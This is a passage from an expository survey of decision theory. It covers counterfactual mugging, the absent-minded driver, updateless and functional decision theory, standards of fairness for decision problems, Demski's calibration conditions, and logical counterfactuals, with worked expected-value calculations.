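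A symmetric version of the problem makes it harder to accept that the agent is right to refuse because the $10,000 is no longer available. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one who always refuses gets nothing. But once the coin has landed, paying has no effect on whether the $10,000 arrives, so a follower of CDT refuses. A follower of EDT might pay if she takes her paying on heads as evidence that she would have paid on tails.

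### The absent-minded driver

Choosing an act and choosing a policy can also lead to different decisions when there is no predictor. In a story by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver is on a road with two junctions that look the same, and at each she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

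Because she can't tell the junctions apart, her policy has to be the same at both. Suppose she continues with probability p. The policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. Its value is then 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always leaving.

Now suppose she has adopted this plan and finds herself at a junction. Every trip reaches the first junction and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so she gives being at the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If she changes her probability of continuing to q at both junctions, she expects 4q − 3q² if she is at the first and 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q if she is at the second. Together these give

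0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This is highest when q is 1/3, so she wants to leave more often than she planned, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect. A driver who always follows this new policy averages only 1 per trip.

Part of the problem is that she changes her policy but keeps the 0.6 calculated from the old one. If she recalculates that probability for each q, the best q is about 0.53, which is closer to 2/3 but still below it. The remaining gap arises because she averages over visits to junctions instead of trips, so a trip that reaches both junctions counts twice.

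A driver who follows CDT can avoid the conflict by considering only her choice at the current junction. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains the difference using information sets, which are groups of decision points that the agent can't tell apart. An agent reasoning by EDT varies her choice throughout the information set, while an agent reasoning by CDT varies it at one point. Suppose the driver keeps her plan of continuing with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If she is at the first junction, continuing is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 and leaving is worth 0. If she is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. The probabilities of being at the first and second junctions are 0.6 and 0.4, so each option has an expected value of 1.6. She therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, and 2/3 is the only probability that makes her indifferent in this way.

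*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general formula for this calculation, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) handles absent-mindedness in its algorithms by using CDT with a matching way of forming beliefs. Here CDT supports the best plan and a natural version of EDT does not, which is awkward for anyone who associates CDT with bad policies. But under CDT the driver has no reason to depart from 2/3 only once she already has that plan, and she found it by comparing policies.

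*Imperfect-Recall Games* recommends judging choices by their effect on the value of the whole plan, at least for artificial agents and teams, partly for a technical reason. Valuing a choice from inside an information set requires dividing by the probability of getting there. If the plan never leads there, that probability is zero and the choice's value is undefined, but the value of the whole plan is still defined.

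*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) argues that the driver's story itself doesn't conflict with classical decision theory. On that view, the conflict comes from modelling the story with an information set that a single trip can cross twice.

### Where in the graph the agent intervenes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents acts and policies in one diagram. A mechanised causal graph contains ordinary variables, such as the agent's decision and the prediction, and gives each a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. When the agent makes only one decision, this rule amounts to a policy.

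In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the decision and to the mechanism of the prediction. As in the graphs of Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT intervenes on the decision, and a follower of FDT intervenes on the decision's parent, which here is the decision rule. A follower of EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the decision rule and therefore about the prediction.

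MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features. A theory is evidential if the agent conditions on its choice, causal if it intervenes on its choice in a graph of physical causes, and functional if it intervenes in a graph that also has arrows for logical connections. A theory is updateful if the agent selects an act and conditions on what it has observed, and updateless if it selects a decision rule without conditioning on observations. This gives six theories, which they apply to three problems.

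| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who would take both boxes get $11,000 on average, because the second box is usually empty. Agents who take only the second box when it is full, and the $1,000 when it is empty, average $990,010. All three updateless theories recommend taking one box when the second is full, while all three updateful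 theories recommend taking both. So the recommendation depends on updatelessness, not on FDT's logical arrows.

Choosing a policy isn't enough by itself. If the agent selects a decision rule but still conditions on seeing the million, its calculation treats the prediction as fixed, and taking both boxes again has the higher expected value. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the term "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". In counterfactual mugging, likewise, the agent has to stop conditioning on heads before the $10,000 can count in favour of paying.

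The logical arrows matter in the twin case, where both players run the same code. In the physical graph, changing the agent's own policy doesn't change its twin's, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. In the logical graph, changing what the code produces changes both players' policies. To avoid having to find such arrows, MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead, which probably makes the same recommendations in any well-defined problem. Updateless EDT needs only correlations between decision rules and outcomes, which a theorist could get by watching similar agents. A theorist could get the causal information that updateless CDT needs by assigning decision rules to agents at random. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would supply what FDT needs.

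Updateless CDT recommends one box here and CDT recommends two, whereas Everitt and colleagues proved that a policy version of CDT adds nothing. The results differ because the graphs differ. In the earlier proof, intervening on a policy means intervening on each future action, and the policy affects the environment only through those actions. The mechanised graph gives the policy its own variable and lets the prediction depend on it. Whether CDT has one version or two therefore depends on whether the theorist includes that variable.

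The same diagram can also represent the driver's problem. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) defines absent-mindedness as one decision rule having arrows to more than one decision. Intervening on the rule changes what she does at both junctions, while intervening on a single decision changes only one.

A causalist who takes both boxes can object that her decision rule was in place before the prediction and that she can't change it now. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT and considers what its policy variable represents and when the policy exists. He accepts that refusing to condition on some observations is counterintuitive, but argues that the theory can't otherwise take account of predictors and simulations, and that refusing helps an agent who needs to give reliable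 assurances.

### Are act theories and policy theories rivals?

Someone could accept all these calculations and still deny that the theories conflict. On this compatibilist view, they answer different questions. EDT and CDT are about which act is best from where the agent now stands, while UDT is about which policy is best. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, attributes this view to Herrmann based on their conversations, and finds a similar one in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, many people have observed that FDT-like theories are trying to do something different from academic decision theory.

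The formal theories give this view some support. The axioms in Joyce's representation theorem don't restrict what can count as an option, so an agent who follows CDT can evaluate policies with the same formula she uses for acts. She can judge before the coin toss that paying is the best policy, and still refuse to pay after heads, without making a mistake in either calculation.

Demski replies that this treats an agent's decisions as if they belonged to separate agents. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. We recognise something as an agent largely because its parts and its decisions serve shared purposes. If that is right, good advice to an agent at one moment shouldn't set it against the same agent at another. (He has a separate argument about calibrated problems, in which the agent's beliefs match what happens when it faces them.)

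He suggests one way to make this precise. An agent's decisions are in conflict if a different set of decisions would be better as judged by the agent in some of its situations, and worse in none. Refusing after both heads and tails in the symmetric coin problem is a conflict in this sense. The agent after heads and the agent after tails each save $100 and cost the other $10,000, like two players defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both paid, each would be better off by $9,900. A compatibilist can still say that refusing is the best act after either result, but then has to accept that a single agent can defect against itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma without making any irrational choice.

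The test has less force in Nesov's original problem. An agent who has seen heads and cares only about what happens given heads is $100 worse off if it pays, so refusing passes the test. Refusing can be called a mistake only with the further claim that the agent should still care about tails as much as it did before the toss. Demski doesn't insist on this, and sketches a version of updatelessness in which an agent may care only about how the coin really lands, and may then refuse. His objection therefore shows that some combinations of locally best acts are bad for everyone concerned, but not that an agent should always follow the policy it would have chosen in advance.

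### Where the prior comes from

Unlike EDT and CDT, UDT also needs the prior as an input, and the agent's present beliefs don't determine it. EDT needs only a decision-point, which is a state of belief and preference together with a set of available acts. A decision-point is also enough for CDT if the beliefs include causal ones.

Take an agent who has seen heads in counterfactual mugging. It is now certain of heads. If its prior probability of tails was t, the policy of paying is worth

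$10,000 × t − $100 × (1 − t) = $10,100 × t − $100,

so UDT recommends paying if t is above about 0.0099. Two agents with the same evidence, the same present beliefs and the same preferences should therefore act differently if one had a prior of 0.5 for tails and the other had a prior of 0.005. A follower of CDT or EDT can forget her prior once she has updated on what she sees.

Demski concedes that UDT's need for a prior is a real drawback. UDT gives the best policy relative to a prior, but no policy is best for every prior, so someone has to supply the prior. This is a small problem for an agent that already has one, as agents in Bayesian theories usually do. It is a bigger problem for a person, who has never been without observations. It also isn't clear which mathematical truths a prior should already contain, which matters if the predictor uses an unknown digit of π instead of a coin.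 Demski suggests storing the prior in the agent's state alongside its present beliefs. That makes a prior available to UDT but doesn't settle which prior to store.

### Choosing a program

Policies leave out the cost of working out what to do. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian included it in their theory of bounded optimality, published in 1995. They fix a machine M and a class of environments E, and look for

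the program p that maximises V(Agent(p, M), E),

where p ranges over the programs that M can run, Agent(p, M) is the behaviour that p produces on M, and V is the expected utility of that behaviour in E.

Suppose each second of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 2. One program answers at once with an act worth 6. Another searches for three seconds and finds an act worth 10, for a net value of 4. The first program is better, even though the second finds a better act. On a machine three times as fast, the search takes one second and its net value is 8, so the second program is better. The best program therefore depends on the hardware, which a table of acts and states doesn't include.

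A bounded-optimal program does at least as well overall as any other program that the machine could run. It doesn't have to calculate expected utilities or choose the best act in every situation. Such a program can still be hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. Once problems are large enough, a program must do as well as the best one would, but it may run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

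Bounded optimality still separates the machine from the rest of the world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring drop this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most general version, the agent is a string of bits inside a larger computation, which runs the agent and can alter it. The problem is to choose the initial bits, up to some maximum length, that maximise the expected utility of what follows. The environment can depend on anything about the agent, because the agent is part of it.

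This generality makes the answer depend heavily on the details. Wyeth expects the best string of bits to depend on what kind of computer the universe resembles, and he knows of no algorithms that have come out of the theory. He also points out that the best thing to build might not be intelligent. It might be a boat, for example, if a flood is coming.

It is also unclear who chooses the program. A running program can't choose itself, although it might be able to choose a successor or rewrite parts of its code. Usually a designer chooses, and for her, installing a program is an ordinary act. Under CDT, she should install a program that takes one box if she acts before Newcomb's predictor examines the machine, and one that takes both if she acts after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty.

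## Which decision problems are well-posed and fair?

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem much richer than two-boxers, and they have long used this as an argument against two-boxing. But for any decision rule, someone can construct a problem in which it does badly, so the argument needs a standard for which problems are fair tests. It also needs problems described completely and consistently enough to determine what happens.

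### The argument from riches

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

Lewis concludes that whether someone has to accept this moral depends on what they think rationality is. Suppose the predictor instead announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Let a be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b the same probability given that she takes both. EDT recommends one box if a is greater than b + 0.001.

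Suppose EDT recommends both boxes. One-boxing is then the irrational choice, so the predictor rewards it. Then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so EDT recommends one box after all. If EDT instead recommends one box, a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, so EDT recommends both. If the two choices are tied, nobody gets the million, and taking both is better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't do what he announced.

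By an evidentialist's standard, announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational, so she can deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently take their riches as proof that one-boxing is rational and two-boxers can consistently reject that proof.

The same argument can count against EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He adds that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. Listing the cases where one theory does better therefore shows little until we know which cases should count.

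In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In Newcomb's problem, most one-boxers face a full box and most two-boxers face an empty one. If we compare only agents who face the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Wells therefore thinks causal decision theorists have a good answer to the old argument that one-boxers end up richer, and he offers a new problem in which the argument works against evidential decision theory. A one-boxer can object that comparing only agents who face the same contents is unfair, because the contents vary with how people choose, and holding them equal removes most of what her rule earns.

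### A standard of fairness

Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone except followers of FDT, regardless of what anyone chooses. Followers of FDT end up poorer, but no choice open to them would have helped. A mind reader could make followers of CDT poorer in the same way. Lewis's impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the payment depends on which theory an agent follows and doesn't make any choice more attractive.

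Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins in problems like this. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to whether the agent will take one box and ignores her reasons. Paying people for following EDT is unfair. So is paying them in one problem for what they would do in another, for example by giving $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They think FDT may match or beat its rivals in all fair problems, and report that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses.

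Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and they use an example to show why it is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT agent's results with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching problem for another agent in general.

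In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box. Schwarz accepts that there is a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

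We can avoid the ambiguity by requiring that any two agents with the same policy have the same chance of each payoff. This requirement doesn't restrict what causes the payoffs, and Newcomb's problem meets it. A causal decision theorist could accept this definition of fairness, but would still deny that the agents who do best in fair problems are the most rational.

### Whose winnings should we count?

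Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she makes this prediction wrongly about 0.09% of agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying, so FDT recommends refusing. (They say that FDT would recommend paying if the error rate were 0.011%. They presumably mean 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110.)

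Among agents who have received the blackmail letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Schwarz prefers to count only these agents. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove it is the right test.

MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, based on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who is certain of each option's outcome to choose the best one. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs about once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note saying that the predictor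 expected Right, so there is a bomb in Left.

FDT recommends Left, because agents who would take Left even after reading the note almost never find a bomb there. If an agent values her life at a trillion dollars, the risk of death under this policy costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average, while the policy saves her $100. The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since the predictor responds only to how it expects the agent to behave. MacAskill objects that a good average doesn't justify choosing certain death over a loss of $100.

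In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child. Suppose his life is worth 10 to him without a child and 2 with one, and never having existed is worth 0. He is 90% sure that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would have only a 10% chance of existing, for an expected value of 1. FDT therefore recommends having a child, which gives him 2. A CDT agent in the same position takes his existence as given, has no child, and gets 10.

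Yudkowsky and Soares might call this problem unfair because the outcome depends on the father's behaviour as well as the son's. But FDT treats the father's choice as another output of the son's decision function, just as it does with the forecast in Newcomb's problem. So Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why Newcomb's problem is fair and this one isn't.

Schwarz also doubts that we can infer the right decision rule from what a designer would build. A designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could give it CDT and enough pride that it would rather suffer than pay. Such an agent would rarely face blackmail, and its refusals would be rational by CDT's standard.

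### Testing theories by experiment

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging decision theories by their results. He compares a decision theorist to a researcher who tests medicines, and asks what the researcher should vary. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory before the predictor makes its forecast, agents with one-boxing theories usually get $1,000,000 and agents with two-boxing theories usually get $1,000. Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem really comes from this choice of what to vary.

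Such an experiment, even an imagined one, must specify the objective chances as well as the agent's beliefs. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is very confident in the predictor, but that doesn't determine who gets rich. Greene therefore constructs a situation in which the agent's probabilities match the objective chances. He also assumes that agents can calculate without limit, and excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they use. If a demon kills followers of CDT, we can't learn from their deaths whether CDT is a good theory, just as we can't learn from a trial whether a drug works if someone has poisoned the patients who took it.

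Greene varies theories mainly because he thinks it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. Once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, he expects the most rational agents to do best. A two-boxer can reply that an empty box is bad luck, since its contents were fixed before she chose. Greene's framework makes the disagreement clearer, but the choice of what to vary already settles whether one-boxing wins.

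Greene also limits what counts as an effect of a theory. His causal version of the experiment begins when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory can't have affected it, and the experiment tests whatever produced her instead of her theory. FDT recommends taking one box in that case too. Greene suspects that no theory gives the best results in every appropriate problem.

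### From decision-points to decision problems

Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, as does Greene. Demski develops this requirement in *coherent care*. He thinks a decision problem should include how the agent reached the decision-point and whether its beliefs are true of an agent that decides as it does. Many philosophers include only the agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at that point.

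Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to acts. A decision problem is a possibly random function from a decision procedure to a world and a utility. The problem can call the procedure on one or more decision-points and use the acts it returns to compute the outcome. A call may represent the agent actually choosing or a predictor working out what the agent would choose.

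The problem can depend only on the procedure's outputs, not its code, so it treats procedures with the same outputs in the same way. This rules out paying an agent for following a particular theory regardless of its outputs, but it doesn't rule out everything that Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair. Unless the theorist adds a restriction, a problem can run the procedure on a decision-point from Newcomb's problem and pay the agent based on the answer.

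A decision problem is calibrated if the beliefs given to the agent match what happens when that agent faces the problem. Demski offers two ways to make this precise.

To check observation calibration, we associate each call with an observation. The procedure has no memory of earlier calls except what the current observation contains. We then run the problem with the procedure in place and find the true probability of each possible world. For every observation o with positive probability, the beliefs in its decision-point must equal the true probabilities conditional on o. The utilities must match in the same way. If o has probability zero, its decision-point can contain any beliefs.

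To check subjective-state calibration, we treat the agent's whole state of belief as the observation. We look at all the runs where that state occurs, including those where it occurs only inside a predictor's forecast. The probability the state assigns to each claim must match how often the claim is true in those runs.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem replaces the gene in the earlier smoking case with a lesion that half of all people have. The lesion raises the probability of smoking from 0.2 to 0.8 and of cancer from 0.1 to 0.6, so 50% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, although smoking does not cause cancer. If smoking has utility 10 and cancer has utility −100, CDT recommends smoking, while EDT recommends abstaining if the agent treats her choice as evidence about the lesion.

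A CDT procedure given this decision-point recommends smoking to everyone, with or without the lesion. Half of these smokers have the lesion, so 35% of them get cancer, although the procedure's beliefs put the figure at 50%. If an EDT procedure recommends abstaining, everyone abstains and 35% still get cancer, although its beliefs put the figure at 20%. The decision problem is therefore miscalibrated for both procedures. Each run calls the procedure only once, so both of Demski's conditions give this result.

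A theorist can repair the problem by correcting the agent's beliefs. EDT also needs a probability of cancer for the act the agent never chooses, so suppose she occasionally departs from her plan at random. If the lesion doesn't affect these departures, the probability of cancer is 0.35 whether she smokes or abstains. EDT then values smoking at −25 and abstaining at −35, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

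This result depends on what causes the departures. Suppose an agent plans to abstain, and carriers depart from that plan four times as often as others. The few who smoke are then mostly carriers, so EDT assigns smoking a value of −40 and abstaining about −35. If she plans to smoke, and people without the lesion depart from that plan four times as often as carriers, the values are about −25 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. EDT recommends abstaining in both cases. Exploration can introduce a new correlation between the lesion and the choice even though calibration removes the original one.

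The tickle defence instead repairs the problem by letting the lesion affect what people want. Suppose 80% of carriers and 20% of others crave cigarettes. As before, a follower of EDT who notices her craving smokes, since her choice is no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose also that smoking itself is worth −1 to people without the craving. Their probability of cancer is 0.2 whatever they do, so their expected utility is −21 if they smoke and −20 if they abstain. Followers of both EDT and CDT smoke if they have the craving and abstain if they don't, so the original statistics hold and the problem is calibrated for both theories.

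In his original version of the defence, Eells assumed that the agent could describe her beliefs and desires completely. Simon Huttegger weakens this assumption by having her learn about them through deliberation.

The defence can also make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied only on an inclination that the agent can feel, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. The defence is less plausible if the predictor simulated her whole deliberation, since she may notice no earlier inclination from which she could infer the simulation's result.

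In an online discussion, one participant called the smoking lesion problem poorly defined because followers of the same theory would all make the same choice. Another replied that this would make Newcomb's problem poorly defined too. But the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision procedure. If every follower of CDT takes both boxes, the predictor can still predict 99% of their choices correctly. The lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so its correlation with smoking disappears when everyone makes the same choice.

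### Transparent Newcomb and its predictor

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both the small box, which holds $1,000, and the large box, which may hold $1,000,000. Descriptions of the problem differ on what the predictor forecasts. Demski's predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if she saw the large box full, and fills it if she would leave the small box. A predictor could instead forecast what she would do if she saw the large box empty, or what she will actually do. The table shows what each policy earns when the predictor is perfect.

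| Policy if the large box is full | Policy if it is empty | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box | Predictor forecasts the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave small box | Leave small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave small box | $0 | $1,001,000 | No correct forecast |
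| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last column shows that assuming the predictor is always right may not determine what happens. If an agent leaves the small box when the large one is full and takes both boxes otherwise, either forecast would come true, while an agent who does the reverse makes every forecast false. The second problem also arises in MacAskill's bomb case. If an agent would take Left on finding a bomb there and Right otherwise, any forecast of her choice would be false.

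Demski says that the differences between the predictors matter little on most theories, but they can change what UDT recommends. If the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, UDT recommends leaving the small box when the large one is full. If it is about what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, the best policy is to take both when the large one is full, as CDT and EDT also advise. Demski states the full-box version, which the rest of this discussion uses, but parts of his analysis describe an agent who sees an empty box.

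If a procedure recommends taking both boxes when the large one is full, the predictor finds this out by running the procedure on that observation, and leaves the large box empty. The agent never really sees a full box, so that observation has probability zero, and observation calibration places no condition on the beliefs that go with it. When she sees the empty box, she correctly believes that it is empty, so the problem is observation-calibrated, and she gets $1,000. The problem is also observation-calibrated for a procedure that recommends taking only the large box when it is full, and an agent who follows that procedure gets $1,000,000.

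Observation calibration lets us compare the two procedures, and leaving the small box does better. In general, if we accept this condition and judge procedures by their average utility, UDT is best by definition, because it chooses the policy with the highest average. A causal decision theorist can accept the condition but reject judging procedures by their averages, as Schwarz does.

The problem fails subjective-state calibration for the procedure that takes both boxes. The predictor's forecast includes the state "I am certain that the large box is full", but the box is empty in those runs. Demski fixes this by having the predictor consider an agent who knows only that the box appears full. The agent must then have accurate beliefs about whether it is full.

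Suppose an agent who leaves the small box gives probability 0.5 to being in the forecast and 0.5 to really standing in front of the boxes. If she is in the forecast, leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the large one, and the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If she is really there, leaving the small box costs her $1,000. Provided she cares about what the real agent receives, leaving it is better by 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. So even a CDT agent who updates on everything she sees will leave the small box.

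Subjective-state calibration therefore favours theories that update, because it excludes problems that give an agent false beliefs inside a forecast. It has two drawbacks. The theorist needs a rule for dividing probability among several calls, such as the 0.5 used here. Adding a forecast nobody acts on can also make a calibrated problem miscalibrated, because it adds another call in which the agent may be mistaken. Observation calibration avoids the second drawback as long as the extra call is calibrated too.

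Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that satisfies subjective-state calibration can be rewritten to satisfy observation calibration, while rewriting in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He leaves open whether the two are equally expressive.

### Can theories advise agents who are wrong about themselves?

Lewis rejected a condition of this kind in his paper *Causal Decision Theory*. He accepted the tickle defence's conclusion that a fully rational agent, who knows her own mind, can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know what they want. A smoker who can't tell whether her craving explains her choice still has to choose, and Lewis wanted a theory of which choice is rational for her.

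Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build an agent with this flaw. He would discount a theory's poor results in a problem that is miscalibrated for it. He usually takes miscalibration as a good sign, because it means an agent using the theory can't face the problem. But real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, so he thinks a more realistic theory would replace calibration with conditions on what agents can learn.

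Lewis and Demski can both be right. A theory can advise a smoker who misunderstands herself, and we can judge whether the advice makes sense given her beliefs. But if she then does badly, the cause may be her false beliefs rather than the theory. So when we compare theories by their results, we need the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, and Lewis's point is no reason to drop that requirement.

One could also regard the smoking lesion as better defined than transparent Newcomb. If the lesion affects people's desires, everything in the problem's description can be true of someone who follows CDT. But in transparent Newcomb the agent sees a full box, which can't happen if the predictor is perfect and she would take both boxes. Demski's definition handles this by letting the predictor call the procedure on the observation of a full box, even if the agent never sees one.

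### Two games and a second player

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford (2010) argue that even the original Newcomb problem is ambiguous, because the arguments for taking one box and for taking two apply to different games. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

In one game, the agent chooses the probability x of taking one box, and the rules fix how the forecast varies with her choice. If the predictor is 99% accurate about each choice, the earlier EDT calculation applies and taking one box has the higher expected payoff. In the other game, the rules fix the probability q that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and the agent chooses x independently of the forecast. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is.

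The predictor's accuracy in the game with a fixed q is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). This equals q for an agent who always takes one box and 1 − q for one who always takes both. Since q and 1 − q can't both be 0.99, no game can have a predictor that is 99% accurate about each kind of agent if its prediction doesn't depend on the agent.

This may explain why people on each side find their answer obvious, but it doesn't end the dispute, because a causal decision theorist can accept the probabilities in the game with an accurate predictor and still take both boxes.

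A 2026 proposal goes further and treats predictors as players with their own interests when they forecast what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. We can always describe such a predictor as a player who forecasts the agent's behaviour and then makes the best response to it.

In this version of the bomb case, the predictor is an extortionist who can lock a company's files and demand $100 to unlock them. If the company refuses, it loses its files, but the extortionist has wasted its effort and risks attracting the police. The extortionist therefore attacks only companies that it expects to pay. A company that always refuses will rarely be attacked, but it will suffer a large loss if the extortionist wrongly predicts that it will pay. The proposal treats that loss as an acceptable consequence of a good policy. In game-theoretic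 terms, FDT picks the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT requires a strategy that remains best at every point the game could reach.

Giving the extortionist interests makes the case better defined, because we can then work out how it will respond to each policy. But the company's best policy now depends on what kind of extortionist it faces. If the extortionist has already committed itself to attacking every company, a policy of refusing won't prevent an attack, and paying $100 is better. The extortionist's interests also don't settle whether we should judge the company by its policy or by what it does after a mistaken attack. Game theorists similarly disagree about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the agent who made it.

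## What would happen if a known program gave a different output?

Demski compares decision procedures by putting each into the same problem and looking at what it earns. An agent already inside the problem can't do this, because it runs only one program, and if that program is deterministic, it gives only one output. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) studies this case. The environment is a deterministic program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent is a deterministic program A() inside it. An ideal decision procedure would take the code of both and identify the agent's best action.

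### A supposition that contradicts arithmetic

Suppose A() outputs "left", and we ask what would happen if it output "right". Lewis's account of counterfactuals handles the question of what would happen if Suzie raised her hand by considering a possible world where a small miracle makes her raise it. But no possible world contains a program whose output differs from what its code entails, just as none contains an even prime greater than 2. A cosmic ray could make a computer print "right", but the computer would then have failed to run A(). A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

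Classical logic doesn't help with such claims, because a contradiction implies everything. "If A() outputs right, the agent gains a million" and "if A() outputs right, the agent loses a million" both hold. Yet people reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This conditional would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ.

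Soares and Fallenstein argue that neither EDT nor CDT describes an ideal procedure in this setting. EDT has to condition on actions with probability zero, and random exploration can again give misleading values. Suppose an agent takes its best action only when a cosmic ray has damaged it. Conditional on that action, the agent is damaged and would pay to be reset, so EDT may prefer a worse action.

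In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmail case for EDT. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The letter explains all this. Once the program has received the letter, EDT recommends paying, because the program loses $100 million given that it pays and $150 million given that it refuses. But a program that pays when it gets the letter loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

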